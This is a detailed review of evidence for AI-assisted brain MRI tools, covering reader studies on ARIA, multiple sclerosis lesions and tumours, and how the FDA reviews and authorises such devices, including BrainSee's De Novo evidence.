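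| Radiologist with the tool | 87 | 13 | 153 | 36% |

Each additional case found would come with about five more false alarms. This may still be worthwhile, since a false alarm usually leads only to another MRI. But the summary also lists unnecessary suspension of the drug among the risks, which would be a real loss for a patient who is tolerating treatment well.

Later evidence points to the same trade-off. Petrella, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Detection of Amyloid-related Imaging Abnormalities (ARIA)*, describe a quality check of an FDA-cleared tool in early clinical use. The tool improved detection of subtle ARIA but reduced specificity. They recommend that hospitals standardise their scans and have an expert interpret them alongside the tool's overlay. Xie, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring of ARIA‐H in Real‐World Patients Receiving Anti‐Amyloid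 Therapy*, ran a different tool, without a radiologist, on 124 follow-up scans from 49 patients at the University of Pennsylvania. It caught 14 of the 15 cases of ARIA-H but also flagged 42 scans that had none, so a radiologist using it would dismiss three false alarms for every real case. Of the 68 scans it cleared, 67 had no ARIA-H, so it may be more useful for ruling ARIA-H out.

### Why a clinic may get different results

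Reader studies differ from clinical practice in more than how common the disease is. The radiologists in the icobrain aria study knew they were looking for ARIA and had nothing else to report. In a clinic, radiologists also have to look for strokes and tumours, often while being interrupted. This could make a tool more valuable, because tired or distracted readers miss more. It could equally make false alarms more harmful, if readers have no time to check them. A reader study can't show which effect is larger.

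The scans may also differ. All 199 patients had taken part in trials of the drug aducanumab, and Icometrix had trained the software on other patients from aducanumab trials. According to the summary, people who qualify for a trial may lack some of the other brain diseases that ordinary patients have.

Scan settings are a more practical obstacle. The software needs two kinds of image, 2D FLAIR for swelling and 2D T2*-weighted gradient echo for bleeding, and it gives a warning instead of a result if a scan doesn't meet its requirements. Oliveira, Vernooij and colleagues (2026), in *Are we ready for amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) monitoring?*, surveyed 422 European neurologists and radiologists in mid-2024, before the drugs were in use there. Of these, 82% had no dedicated ARIA protocol, and the images they most often considered necessary were 3D FLAIR and susceptibility-weighted.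 Hospitals that scanned that way would have got warnings from this product.

### Which doctors gain

Radiologists who are new to ARIA can learn a lot from a tool. Experienced readers of a familiar sign may gain less from one, or pay less attention to it. In *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, two senior neuroradiologists in Oslo rated shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4 in 366 memory-clinic patients. For some patients, they also had a NeuroQuant report giving the hippocampal volume as a percentile for age and sex.

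Each neuroradiologist rated each patient only once, so that they wouldn't remember a patient from an earlier rating. One rated the first 190 patients unaided and the remaining 176 with the report, and the other did the reverse. This design requires fewer ratings, but it mixes any difference between the two neuroradiologists' habits into the comparison between aided and unaided ratings. The statistical test accounted for chance in which patients were chosen, but not in which neuroradiologists were, so the results apply more to these two than to neuroradiologists in general.

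| Task | Rating by eye | Rating with NeuroQuant | NeuroQuant alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dementia or only subjective complaints, all ages | AUC 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Same, patients aged 65 or under | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Same, patients over 65 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Alzheimer's disease or another cause | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The overall gain from 0.76 to 0.79 was not statistically significant. NeuroQuant alone did significantly better than the neuroradiologists, even when they had its report. In the icobrain aria study, by contrast, radiologists with the tool detected ARIA-E better than either the radiologists or the tool alone. The Oslo team suspects that its readers gave the software little weight because they had a lot of experience with the visual scale and little with the software. That seems plausible, but a percentile is also a finer measure than a five-point scale, which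 tends to raise the AUC.

Older patients benefited from the report, perhaps because it corrects for the brain shrinkage that is normal at their age. But this is only one subgroup, and results for younger patients were slightly worse with it. None of the three methods was much better than guessing at identifying whether the cause was Alzheimer's disease, which is what a memory clinic most needs to know.

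Earlier experiments had conflicting results about who benefits. The Oslo paper cites one by Chagué and colleagues, in which computer-generated maps improved the diagnoses of junior but not senior radiologists, and one by Pemberton and colleagues, in which volume reports helped mainly the experienced readers. This could be because a coloured map shows novices where to look, while a volume report is useful only to someone who knows what it leaves out.

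In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulges in brain arteries, inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with a tool. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the group was so small that this drop could be chance. Very experienced readers' results hardly changed. The novices apparently accepted most of what the tool marked, right or wrong, a habit known as automation bias. A hospital where trainees read scans at night might therefore get both more benefit and more false alarms from the tool than one staffed by specialists.

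Testing doctors on difficult cases also makes a tool's benefit look larger. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* used 130 scans from the quarter of stroke cases that its researchers had classed as challenging. With the tool, readers' sensitivity rose from 75% to 91%, while their specificity fell from 89% to 84%. Readers would have had less room to improve on the easier three-quarters of strokes.

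### New lesions in multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, new lesions on a follow-up scan suggest that the patient's current drug is not working well enough. Barnett, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world clinical validation for AI-based MRI monitoring in multiple sclerosis*, ran a tool called iQ-MS on 397 pairs of scans from routine care, taken about a year apart, and compared its findings with the radiologists' original reports. Of the 60 pairs with a new or growing lesion, the tool identified 56 (93%) and the radiologists identified 35 (58%). Among the other 337 pairs, the tool gave 8 false alarms and the radiologists gave 4.

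Those figures are impressive, but they compare the tool alone with radiologists alone. No radiologist in the study wrote a report with the tool's help, so the gap shows how much room there was for improvement, not how much radiologists would have improved by using the tool. The gap also depended on who wrote the report. For scans with consistent settings that specialist neuroradiologists had reported, sensitivity was 91% for the tool and 76% for the reports. The experts who set the correct answers looked again only at pairs where the tool, the reports and a research laboratory had disagreed, so a lesion that all three missed counted as absent.

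In *Evaluation of two AI techniques for the detection of new T2/FLAIR lesions*, Mastilović, Heinzlef and colleagues (2025) had doctors use the software, but the study was small. It covered 35 patients, most with many old lesions, and found 21 new lesions. The abstract reports these in 19 patients and the results section in nine, but only nine fits the reported sensitivities. A neuroradiologist with 15 years of experience and a trainee with four years read each patient's scans using Jazz, which lines up the old and new images so the reader can flick between them. Six months later they used Pixyl.Neuro.MS, which colours in the lesions it classifies as new.

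| Reading | New lesions found, out of 21 |
| --- | --- |
| Original hospital reports | 8 |
| Neuroradiologist with Jazz | 19 |
| Trainee with Jazz | 17 |
| Neuroradiologist with Pixyl.Neuro.MS | 19 |
| Trainee with Pixyl.Neuro.MS | 20 |

The study doesn't show that the software caused all of the improvement. Other radiologists wrote the original reports during routine work, while the two readers were looking only for new lesions. These readers never read the scans without software, so the study can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of looking harder. Jazz does not point out new lesions, yet with its help both readers found at least twice as many as the hospital reports listed. Much of the gain may therefore come from well-aligned images and undivided attention.

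The same two readers also decided by consensus which lesions were real, and they took the software's output into account. This incorporation bias would tend to raise the scores of the assisted readings.

The experiment is more convincing on false alarms. On its own, Pixyl.Neuro.MS wrongly marked 61 lesions as new, many of them image artefacts or errors in aligning the two scans. It reported new lesions in 19 of the 26 patients who had none. The neuroradiologist rejected all of those false reports, and the trainee accepted one. Readers with time and a single question to answer can evidently filter out a noisy tool's mistakes.

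### Reading time

Manufacturers often promise that software will save time, but studies disagree on whether it does. Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, found that their tool slowed both junior and senior radiologists and did not significantly improve their sensitivity. The other aneurysm experiment found that the software saved about a quarter of the time.

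| Task | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARIA, median per patient (FDA summary) | 2 min 34 s | 2 min 21 s |
| Aneurysms, mean per scan (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection*) | 2 min 59 s | 2 min 16 s |
| Aneurysms (Di Noto and colleagues) | Shorter | Longer |
| Brain tumour report, neuroradiologist A, mean per case | 1 min 26 s | 56 s |
| Brain tumour report, neuroradiologist B, mean per case | 3 min 22 s | 2 min 41 s |

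The tumour figures come from the study that used the tool first, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*. Two neuroradiologists, A and B, reported on 30 patients with and without DeepBT Detector-Plus, and only A's time saving was statistically significant. Both found nearly all the tumours either way, but with the tool they marked fewer things that were not tumours. The reported percentages imply that A's false marks fell from five to one and B's from nine to four. None of the patients had a glioma. All 30 had a tumour, so the study could not test how often the tool would mislead a doctor about a healthy brain.

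Reading the scan is also a small part of the job. The tumour study did not time looking up the patient's history, comparing older scans, signing the report or telling the referring doctor. It cites earlier measurements of 10 to 18 minutes for the whole process of interpreting a brain MRI. Oliveira and colleagues found that 53% of the clinicians they surveyed expected an ARIA reading and report to take 10 to 30 minutes. A saving of 13 seconds is negligible by comparison. In multiple sclerosis, Mastilović and colleagues recorded the time with each tool as an addition to the ordinary reading, averaging 2 minutes 46 seconds with Pixyl.Neuro.MS and 3 minutes 33 seconds with Jazz.

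Software is more likely to save doctors time when they outline tumours for treatment. In the second half of the tumour study, a neurosurgeon and a radiation oncologist each outlined the same tumours both from scratch and by correcting the software's drafts. One took 55 minutes for all the cases by hand and 5 minutes with the drafts, and the other took 184 and 44 minutes. With the drafts, their outlines also matched an independent panel's slightly better (average Dice scores rose from 0.81 to 0.87 and from 0.83 to 0.87).

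The time savings are probably exaggerated, because the doctors were timed only while drawing, editing or confirming an outline, not while looking through the scan. For the faster doctor, the median saving was 100%, so in at least half the cases the recorded editing time was close to zero. The doctor presumably accepted those drafts unchanged. The timing doesn't show how carefully the doctor checked them first, which a hospital would want to know.

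Evidence on cancers that have spread to the brain is also encouraging. *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases* cites a randomised crossover study at several centres, by Luo and colleagues, in which AI help made radiologists faster and more accurate at outlining these tumours. The study randomised the readings, not the patients' care. Software can also help by improving the image instead of marking tumours on it. In *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis*, two readers found 86% of 281 tumours on enhanced images and 79% on standard ones. Most of the gain was in tumours under 5 millimetres.

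### Agreement among readers

Patients benefit if the result of a scan does not depend on who reads it. In the icobrain aria study, agreement among the 16 radiologists on the severity of ARIA-E rose from 0.72 without the tool to 0.81 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. For ARIA-H, it rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

However, readers who all copy the same tool will agree perfectly, including on its mistakes, so greater agreement is more useful if the readers also become more accurate. *Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software* (Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues, 2025) checked this, apparently with the same 16 readers and 199 patients. On a measure of agreement about ARIA-E grades, three experts scored 0.88 with one another. The radiologists' agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 unaided to 0.83 with the tool, while the software alone scored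 0.85. As in Oslo, the doctors might have done a little better by deferring to the software, at least on this narrow task. The study doesn't count as a second confirmation, because it was the manufacturer's new analysis of what appear to be the same readings.

The tumour study measured agreement by comparing the wording of the two neuroradiologists' reports, which were more similar when both had the tool. This is weaker evidence because both neuroradiologists worked from the same list of tumour locations and sizes.

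### Treatment decisions and patient outcomes

None of the studies in this section randomised patients to have their scans read with or without a tool, and none measured whether treatment changed or health improved. The two closest to everyday practice, Barnett and colleagues' study of routine scans and Petrella and colleagues' quality check, concern what the software or the radiologist detected. Cao and colleagues, whose review of AI in multiple sclerosis and related diseases covers papers up to July 2026, say the value of automated lesion measurement depends on evidence that it changes diagnostic or treatment decisions. They present their review as a map of applications, not as proof of clinical benefit. The randomised stroke trial that Zahran and colleagues describe remains the closest to a test of whether a tool changes treatment or improves health, but it used CT, and it found faster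 treatment without establishing better recovery.

Barnett and colleagues' study gives a rough upper limit on how often the tool could change treatment. Out of 397 pairs of scans, the tool correctly identified disease activity in 21 more than the reports did. If radiologists had accepted all of these findings and neurologists had changed treatment each time, about 5% of follow-up scans would have led to a different decision. The true figure would be lower, because neurologists also consider symptoms and side effects, and may not act on one small lesion. A few per cent a year might still matter a great deal in a disease that people live with for decades.

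According to the Icometrix summary, finding subtle ARIA cases earlier allows doctors to adjust the dose before the condition gets worse. This is reasonable to expect because the severity grade already guides dosing, but many cases cause no symptoms and some would have cleared up without harm. Testing whether assisted reading improves patients' health would take a large trial. If 2% of treated patients suffered serious harm from ARIA and assisted reading halved that, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted changes in dosing would need far fewer patients, but researchers would have to judge whether each change was right, because false alarms also lead doctors to pause treatment.

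## How does the US regulator decide?

The evidence the FDA requires depends on how risky it considers that type of device and on the intended use the company claims. Reader studies and patient trials are expensive, and the FDA does not require them for every device. Companies rarely run outcome trials voluntarily. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

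### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, most of which companies can sell without prior review. Class II covers devices of moderate risk, including software that measures the brain or marks lesions on MRI. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as implanted pacemakers. For class II, the FDA can add special controls, which are testing, labelling and monitoring requirements for one type of device.

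A device can reach the US market by three routes. The counts in the table come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

| Route | What the company has to show | AI devices authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo | A new type of device is safe and effective enough for class I or II | 40 |
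| Premarket approval | A class III device is safe and effective, usually on the evidence of clinical trials | 21 |

In a 510(k), the company names an older device, called the predicate, and the new device must have the same intended use. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports a median of 142 days from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025.

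A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. De Novo lets the company ask the FDA to put the device in a lower class. If the agency agrees, it writes special controls for the new type, and later companies can use the first device as their predicate. BrainSee and neuropacs took this route. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) reports that NEXT-Cue, which the FDA cleared in October 2026, also predicts progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease within five years.

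The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and 1,230 of them (76%) were in radiology. The true number of AI devices is probably higher. The FDA says on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and that the list is not comprehensive. The September update also only covers decisions through 29 June, so it leaves out NEXT-Cue.

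### How intended use sets the evidence

Two products that run the same neural network can face different rules if their makers claim different things about them. Suppose a company has software that finds bright patches in the brain's white matter. The table shows which section of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR) would probably apply to each claim the company might make.

| What the company claims | Likely rule | Main evidence |
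| --- | --- | --- |
| It outlines the patches and reports their volume | 892.2050, image management and processing | Agreement with expert outlines |
| It marks patches that a radiologist might miss | 892.2070, medical image analysers | Radiologists detect more with it |
| It marks patches and rates how suspicious each one is | 892.2090, detection and diagnosis | Radiologists detect and diagnose better with it |
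| It moves scans with new patches up the queue | 892.2080, triage and notification | Effective triage, such as faster reading of urgent scans |
| It reports that the patient has multiple sclerosis | None yet | Whatever the FDA sets in a De Novo decision |

A further rule, 892.2060, covers software that rates a lesion suspected of being cancer after the doctor has picked it out.

Innolitics' *CMN Capillary Function with Oncology Virtual Expert* reproduces the special controls for 892.2050, which consist of three voluntary standards: DICOM (the usual format for medical images), JPEG compression, and a test pattern for checking displays. None of them concerns accuracy. Reviewers instead assess a measuring tool's accuracy by comparing the tool with its predicate. For detection and diagnosis software, the special controls do require evidence that the software improves readers' performance.

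GBrain MRI's indications exclude detecting the patches it outlines, probably because a claim to detect them would put the product under a rule that calls for a reader study.

A review under 892.2050 does not test whether a tool that measures brain volumes helps doctors make better diagnoses. There is a reasonable case for treating measurement more leniently, because the doctor still decides what a small hippocampus means. But a report that compares each volume with those of healthy people and prints the low ones in red also suggests which findings are abnormal, and doctors will use it to help decide whether a patient has dementia.

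### A 510(k) for a tumour-measuring tool

On 22 June 2026 the FDA cleared Oncology Virtual Expert, software from the Danish company Cercare Medical that outlines gliomas on MRI and calculates their volume. The company's summary, which the FDA published with its decision, describes a typical path to clearance for such a product.

Cercare states that its software is intended for adults with a "pathologically proven glioma", so a laboratory has already identified the tumour. Trained professionals may use the output as additional information, but not for primary diagnosis.

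Cercare names NS-HGlio, from Neosoma, as the predicate for its software. Both products outline the part of the tumour that brightens with contrast agent and the abnormal area around it, and both track the volumes over time. Cercare's software runs on the hospital's own computers, while NS-HGlio depends on the cloud. Cercare's software also collects blood-flow measurements inside the outlined area. The company argues that these differences raise no new questions of safety or performance.

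The test used 425 scans from 100 patients in a University of Missouri collection. An algorithm called STAPLE combined several outlines of each tumour into one, giving more weight to annotators it estimated to be more reliable, and two neuroradiologists approved the final version. Cercare tested its own software and the predicate separately against these outlines.

This is a fair way to compare two measuring tools, since both are tested on the same scans against the same reference standard. But all the patients come from one university's collection, and with about four scans each, the 425 scans provide much less information than scans of 425 different people would. The test also only shows how a product compares with its predicate, so if NS-HGlio outlined tumours poorly, an equally poor product would still count as equivalent. And if each new product scored 0.02 below its predicate, and the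 FDA accepted that each time, the fifth new product in the chain would score 0.10 below the original.

The summary does not describe any test in which doctors read scans with the software, or any test of whether the software changed a diagnosis or treatment. The company did not need these tests because it claimed only that the software measures known tumours, and it compared the software with another product that does the same.

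### What a Dice score of 0.82 means

According to AuntMinnie's *Cercare Medical gets FDA clearance for brain tumor segmentation AI*, the company reported a Dice score of 0.82 across 100 patients. Dice is twice the volume shared by the tool's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes, so the same score can describe different errors. If the expert's outline encloses 20 cubic centimetres, a tool could score 0.82 by marking about 14 of them and nothing else, or by marking all 20 and about 9 more outside the outline.

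| Software outline | Shared volume | Dice | Error in total volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cm³, partly in the wrong place | 16.4 cm³ | 0.82 | None |
| 13.9 cm³, entirely inside the expert's outline | 13.9 cm³ | 0.82 | 30% too small |

A surgeon or radiation oncologist would care about the misplaced outline in the first row, and someone who wants the tumour's size would care more about the error in the second. For a doctor checking whether a tumour has grown, neither error matters much if the software repeats it every time. A program that always measures 30% too low will still show a 40% rise as 40%. An error that varies from scan to scan can look like growth, and a Dice score from single scans doesn't measure that variation. Cercare's indications partly address this with an instruction to compare scans from the same scanner model with consistent settings.

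### Tools for multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease

AI-Rad Companion Brain MR, from Siemens, measures brain structures and white-matter lesions, and finds new or enlarged lesions at follow-up. Its follow-up test included patients with multiple sclerosis and patients with Alzheimer's disease, scanned on machines from three manufacturers. Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion Brain MR* lists no clinical data for the product, only a comparison with manual outlines by three radiologists.

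| Measure | All lesions, 100 people | New or enlarged lesions, 165 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dice score | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between software and expert volumes | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The F1 score uses the same formula as Dice but counts lesions instead of measuring volume. If the experts mark 30 lesions, the software marks 30, and 20 of them match, F1 is 2 × 20 / 60, or 0.67.

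Software can have a correlation of 0.96 for total lesion volume but a Dice score of 0.60, because disagreements about the edges of small lesions lower the Dice score sharply. Those disagreements partly cancel when the software adds up the total, and total lesion volume differs so much between patients that the software can rank them correctly even with rough outlines.

The right-hand column matters more in multiple sclerosis, where a new lesion can prompt a change of drug. The correlation in that column is clearly weaker. If the software's misses and false marks were equally common, an F1 score of 0.71 would mean that it missed about three in ten new lesions and about three in ten of its marks were wrong. A radiologist might correct most of those errors, as the readers did with Pixyl.Neuro.MS, but the clearance did not depend on evidence of this.

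Another cleared product, from the Sydney Neuroimaging Analysis Centre, drew on scans of more than 1,500 people with multiple sclerosis collected over ten years. Innolitics reports that the final test of all the product's functions covered 81 patients. The centre used its own archive and public scans of healthy people for both development and testing. If the 81 patients came from that archive, the test was internal.

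For Alzheimer's disease, one clearance shows how much the claim matters. The product measures brain structures on MRI or CT in patients with conditions including dementia, multiple sclerosis, depression and head injury (Innolitics reproduces its indications). It doesn't diagnose dementia. It falls under 21 CFR 892.2050, and its maker tested it as a measuring tool.

Icometrix claims that its icobrain aria software helps radiologists find and grade ARIA in people taking anti-amyloid drugs, which puts it under 892.2090. The company therefore tested the software both alone and in the study with 16 radiologists. Its predicate was OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures on X-rays. In the FDA's published summary, Icometrix argues that the different disease, images and patients raise no new questions, because both products help radiologists locate and characterise an abnormality while they read.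 The predicate determined what kind of study Icometrix had to run, but it provides no real benchmark for the result, because a fracture tool can't show how much better radiologists should become at finding brain swelling.

### Can any authorised tool name a tumour or diagnose multiple sclerosis?

No authorised tool appears to name a tumour's type or diagnose multiple sclerosis from MRI. Cercare's software is for gliomas that pathologists have already confirmed. Neosoma Brain Mets outlines metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body) that doctors have already diagnosed. Its indications, reproduced in Innolitics' *Neosoma Brain Mets*, rule out using it to detect tumours for diagnosis, and a medical professional has to confirm or correct every outline. The multiple sclerosis products measure lesions, and the neurologist makes the diagnosis.

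This conclusion is provisional because the FDA's list is incomplete. But a multiple sclerosis classifier would have no obvious predicate, so it would probably need a De Novo decision. The list has only 40 of those, so one would be hard to overlook. The conclusion is a little less certain for tumour tools, because a company might try to fit one under the existing rule for lesions suspected of being cancer.

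### Guidance on AI devices and software updates

In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its draft advice on what companies should submit for AI devices of any type. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the model, how staff will use it, where the training and test data came from, and how they kept the two apart. It also asks how experts set the reference standard, how performance varies between groups of patients, and how the company will monitor the product after sale. One appendix contains an example of a model card, which is a short, standard summary of a product's data, performance and limits. Another contains an example of a 510(k) summary that includes a model card.

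Most of this would help a hospital compare products, but the guidance does not seem to be final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version on the lower-priority B-list for the year that ended on 30 September 2026. IntuitionLabs still described the guidance as a draft in a guide updated in mid-October. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, so a company may meet the legal requirements in another way. The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI and issued a discussion paper on it in August (FDA, 2026). Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI.

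The FDA has finished its guidance on updates. Retraining a neural network can change its answers, and a company normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead ask the agency to approve planned changes in advance, as part of a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval application. The plan has three parts:

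- a description of the changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects, including risks

For example, a company that wants its lesion software to work on a new model of scanner might commit in its plan to retrain on scans from that machine, test the result on 100 new patients, and release the update only if the Dice score is at least 0.60 and accuracy on the older scanners has not dropped. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release the update without another submission. It could not use the plan to start reporting that patients have multiple sclerosis, because that would be a new intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes what the guidance also covers, including labelling and when a change still needs a new submission.

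A plan's value depends on how it tests each update. If the company tries ten retrained versions on the same 100 patients and releases the best, some of the improvement will be luck, as with the best of the 71 multiple sclerosis models. Testing each update on new patients would prevent this but cost more. IntuitionLabs reports that only 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had an approved plan.

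### The attempt to exempt radiology AI from review

Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, proposed a much larger change. Its petition, which the FDA received on 22 October 2025, asked the agency to exempt the four types of software that detect, diagnose or triage (892.2060 to 892.2090) from 510(k) review under certain conditions. A company that already had one clearance for such a product would be able to sell new ones without review, but new triage tools would be exempt only if the company already had a cleared triage tool.

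In return, these companies would have to monitor their products after sale and train users. *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*, the company's press release, adds that the existing special controls would still apply, along with inspections, recalls and reports of harm. Companies would therefore still have needed to run reader studies where the rules required them, but the FDA would not have checked the results before sale.

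Harrison.ai argued that the US process is burdensome and poorly suited to software that changes quickly. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company's petition claimed that, as a result, companies often sell a reduced version of their product in the United States. Cercare's software is a small example, since only the version outside the US outlines dead tissue within a tumour. The summary gives no reason for this difference, so the example is weak evidence that the US process caused it.

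The petition drew more than 45 comments, and most opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America objected that radiology AI can miss a finding without anyone noticing, and that success with one product is little evidence of success with the next (RSNA, 2026). A company whose product reads mammograms well, for example, has not shown that it can build one that tracks brain cancer. The society also thought monitoring after sale was not developed enough to replace review. It agreed that the current system handles updates badly, and wanted the FDA to require change plans and let hospitals report performance problems directly.

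The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) was less hostile and listed conditions for an exemption, such as public model cards and membership of an independent national registry. The college's members worried that hospitals would have to check the software without being paid for that work, and that small practices could not do it. The college also noted that 510(k) summaries are the main public source of information about these products, and that exempt products would not have them.

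One of the college's suggestions is harder to defend. It thought the FDA might drop the requirement to show that readers improve, and rely on the software's accuracy alone, if only doctors qualified to read the images unaided could use an exempt product. But qualified doctors do not always use accurate software well. The Oslo neuroradiologists did worse with NeuroQuant's report than NeuroQuant did by itself, and a test of the software alone would not have shown this.

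The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency held that a past clearance does not prove that a company is competent to develop other products. Its best evidence was that, for one product code in this field, it had put every 510(k) it eventually cleared over several years on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from companies with an earlier authorisation. A hold means that the FDA wanted more information, so the holds do not show how many of the products would have harmed patients. They could also mean that the agency's expectations are hard to guess. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that one clearance teaches a company to test its next product properly.

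The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice a faulty product, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when they read the scan. The icobrain aria study supports the FDA's view. Radiologists in the study raised roughly twice as many false alarms for ARIA-E when they used the software, even though they could see the original images beside its marks.

Under the exemption, software that measures the hippocampus on brain MRI would still have needed a 510(k), because it falls under 892.2050, which the petition did not cover. But Icometrix, which already had clearance for icobrain aria, could have sold its next detection tool without a 510(k), even though missing an abnormality is likely to do more harm than getting a volume slightly wrong.

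The FDA suggested that companies instead use change plans and early meetings with its reviewers. Change plans address only part of Harrison.ai's complaint. They speed up changes to a product the agency has already reviewed, but a company with an entirely new detection tool still has to submit it for review.

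## What evidence did the FDA accept for the first tools that predict or name a brain disease?

BrainSee and neuropacs reached the market through the FDA's De Novo route. The main clinical evidence for each was one study of how often the software was right. Neither study compared doctors' assessments of patients with and without the software, or tested whether using it improved patients' health.

### How Darmiyan tested BrainSee

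A doctor using BrainSee uploads a T1-weighted MRI (the standard anatomical scan) to a website and enters the patient's age, sex and two scores. The scores come from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, a clinician's rating of memory, judgement and everyday functioning.

The resulting score shows how closely the patient resembles earlier patients who progressed to Alzheimer's dementia. Alzforum described a score of 70 as a 70% chance of dementia, which would be true only if the software were calibrated. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives results only for the cut-off of 50.

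Darmiyan, the company that makes BrainSee, tested it on existing records from 27 North American hospitals. A panel of clinicians had diagnosed each patient at two or more visits. Darmiyan labelled patients "converters" if they developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years, and "non-converters" if they still had only mild cognitive impairment after at least five years. Three physicians confirmed every label.

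Clinicians diagnosed dementia using the 1984 criteria for "probable" Alzheimer's disease, which rely on symptoms. BrainSee therefore predicts a clinician's diagnosis, which autopsies contradict fairly often. Neither of its two labels clearly fits a patient who recovers or develops a different dementia.

The patients were selected in other ways too. They needed impairment in at least two areas of thinking, so someone with only memory problems would not have qualified. Darmiyan also excluded people with a stroke, Parkinson's disease, a brain tumour or a poor-quality scan. That left 198 patients with a known outcome.

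| | Score above 50 | Score below 50 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developed Alzheimer's dementia | 86 | 32 | 118 |
| Did not | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 89 | 109 | 198 |

Sensitivity was 72.9% (95% confidence interval 64.9% to 80.9%) and specificity was 96.3% (92.1% to 100%). The PPV was 96.6% and the NPV 70.6%.

### The 209 patients without a settled outcome

Darmiyan excluded another 209 patients who met the entry criteria because it could not label them. Most had not completed five years of follow-up because they had joined late, withdrawn consent, missed visits or lost touch. These reasons suggest that the patients were volunteers in long-term research, who often differ from ordinary clinic patients.

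Excluding the 209 patients who left the study before their outcome was settled probably raised the share who progressed, because patients who developed dementia counted as soon as they did, while the others had to stay for five years to count. In the final sample, 118 of 198 patients (60%) progressed. If none of the 209 had progressed, the share among all 407 eligible patients would have been 29%. Some surely did progress after they left, so the true share was probably between 29% and 60%.

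Both predictive values depend on this share. The table applies BrainSee's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients.

| Share who progress | True positives | False positives | PPV | False negatives | True negatives | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 437 | 15 | 97% | 163 | 385 | 70% |
| 30% | 219 | 26 | 89% | 81 | 674 | 89% |
| 15% | 109 | 32 | 77% | 41 | 818 | 95% |

If 30% of a clinic's patients progress, the positive and negative predictive values are both about 89%. A high score is then less likely to be correct than it was in the study, and a low score is more likely to be correct.

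The specificity is also uncertain because it rests on three errors among 80 people. The FDA calculated its confidence interval with a simple formula that works badly near 100%, and a better method gives roughly 90% to 99%. If the specificity were 90% and 30% of patients progressed, the PPV would be 76%. The calculation also assumes that BrainSee would have done equally well on the 209 missing patients, which nobody can check.

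### Why the FDA accepted a missed goal

Before the study, Darmiyan set a goal of more than 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the goal easily, but sensitivity missed it because the lower end of its confidence interval was 64.9%. BrainSee found 86 of the 118 patients who progressed and would have needed to find about 92 for the whole interval to be above 70%.

The FDA accepted the result because a patient with a falsely low score already has a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and will probably keep seeing a doctor. The agency also noted that Darmiyan had tuned the software to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing more cases. That choice is easy to defend because a wrong prediction of dementia causes distress and may lead to unnecessary tests or drugs.

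The argument about follow-up holds only if doctors do not find a low score reassuring. BrainSee's labelling includes a warning that a false negative may delay treatment and falsely reassure a family. Yet Kaveh Vejdani of Darmiyan told Alzforum that BrainSee could serve as an initial screening test, after which patients with a low probability could look into other explanations for their symptoms. In the study, 32 of the 109 patients with low scores (29%) went on to develop Alzheimer's dementia. A first screening test usually needs high sensitivity, but BrainSee's sensitivity is lower than its specificity.

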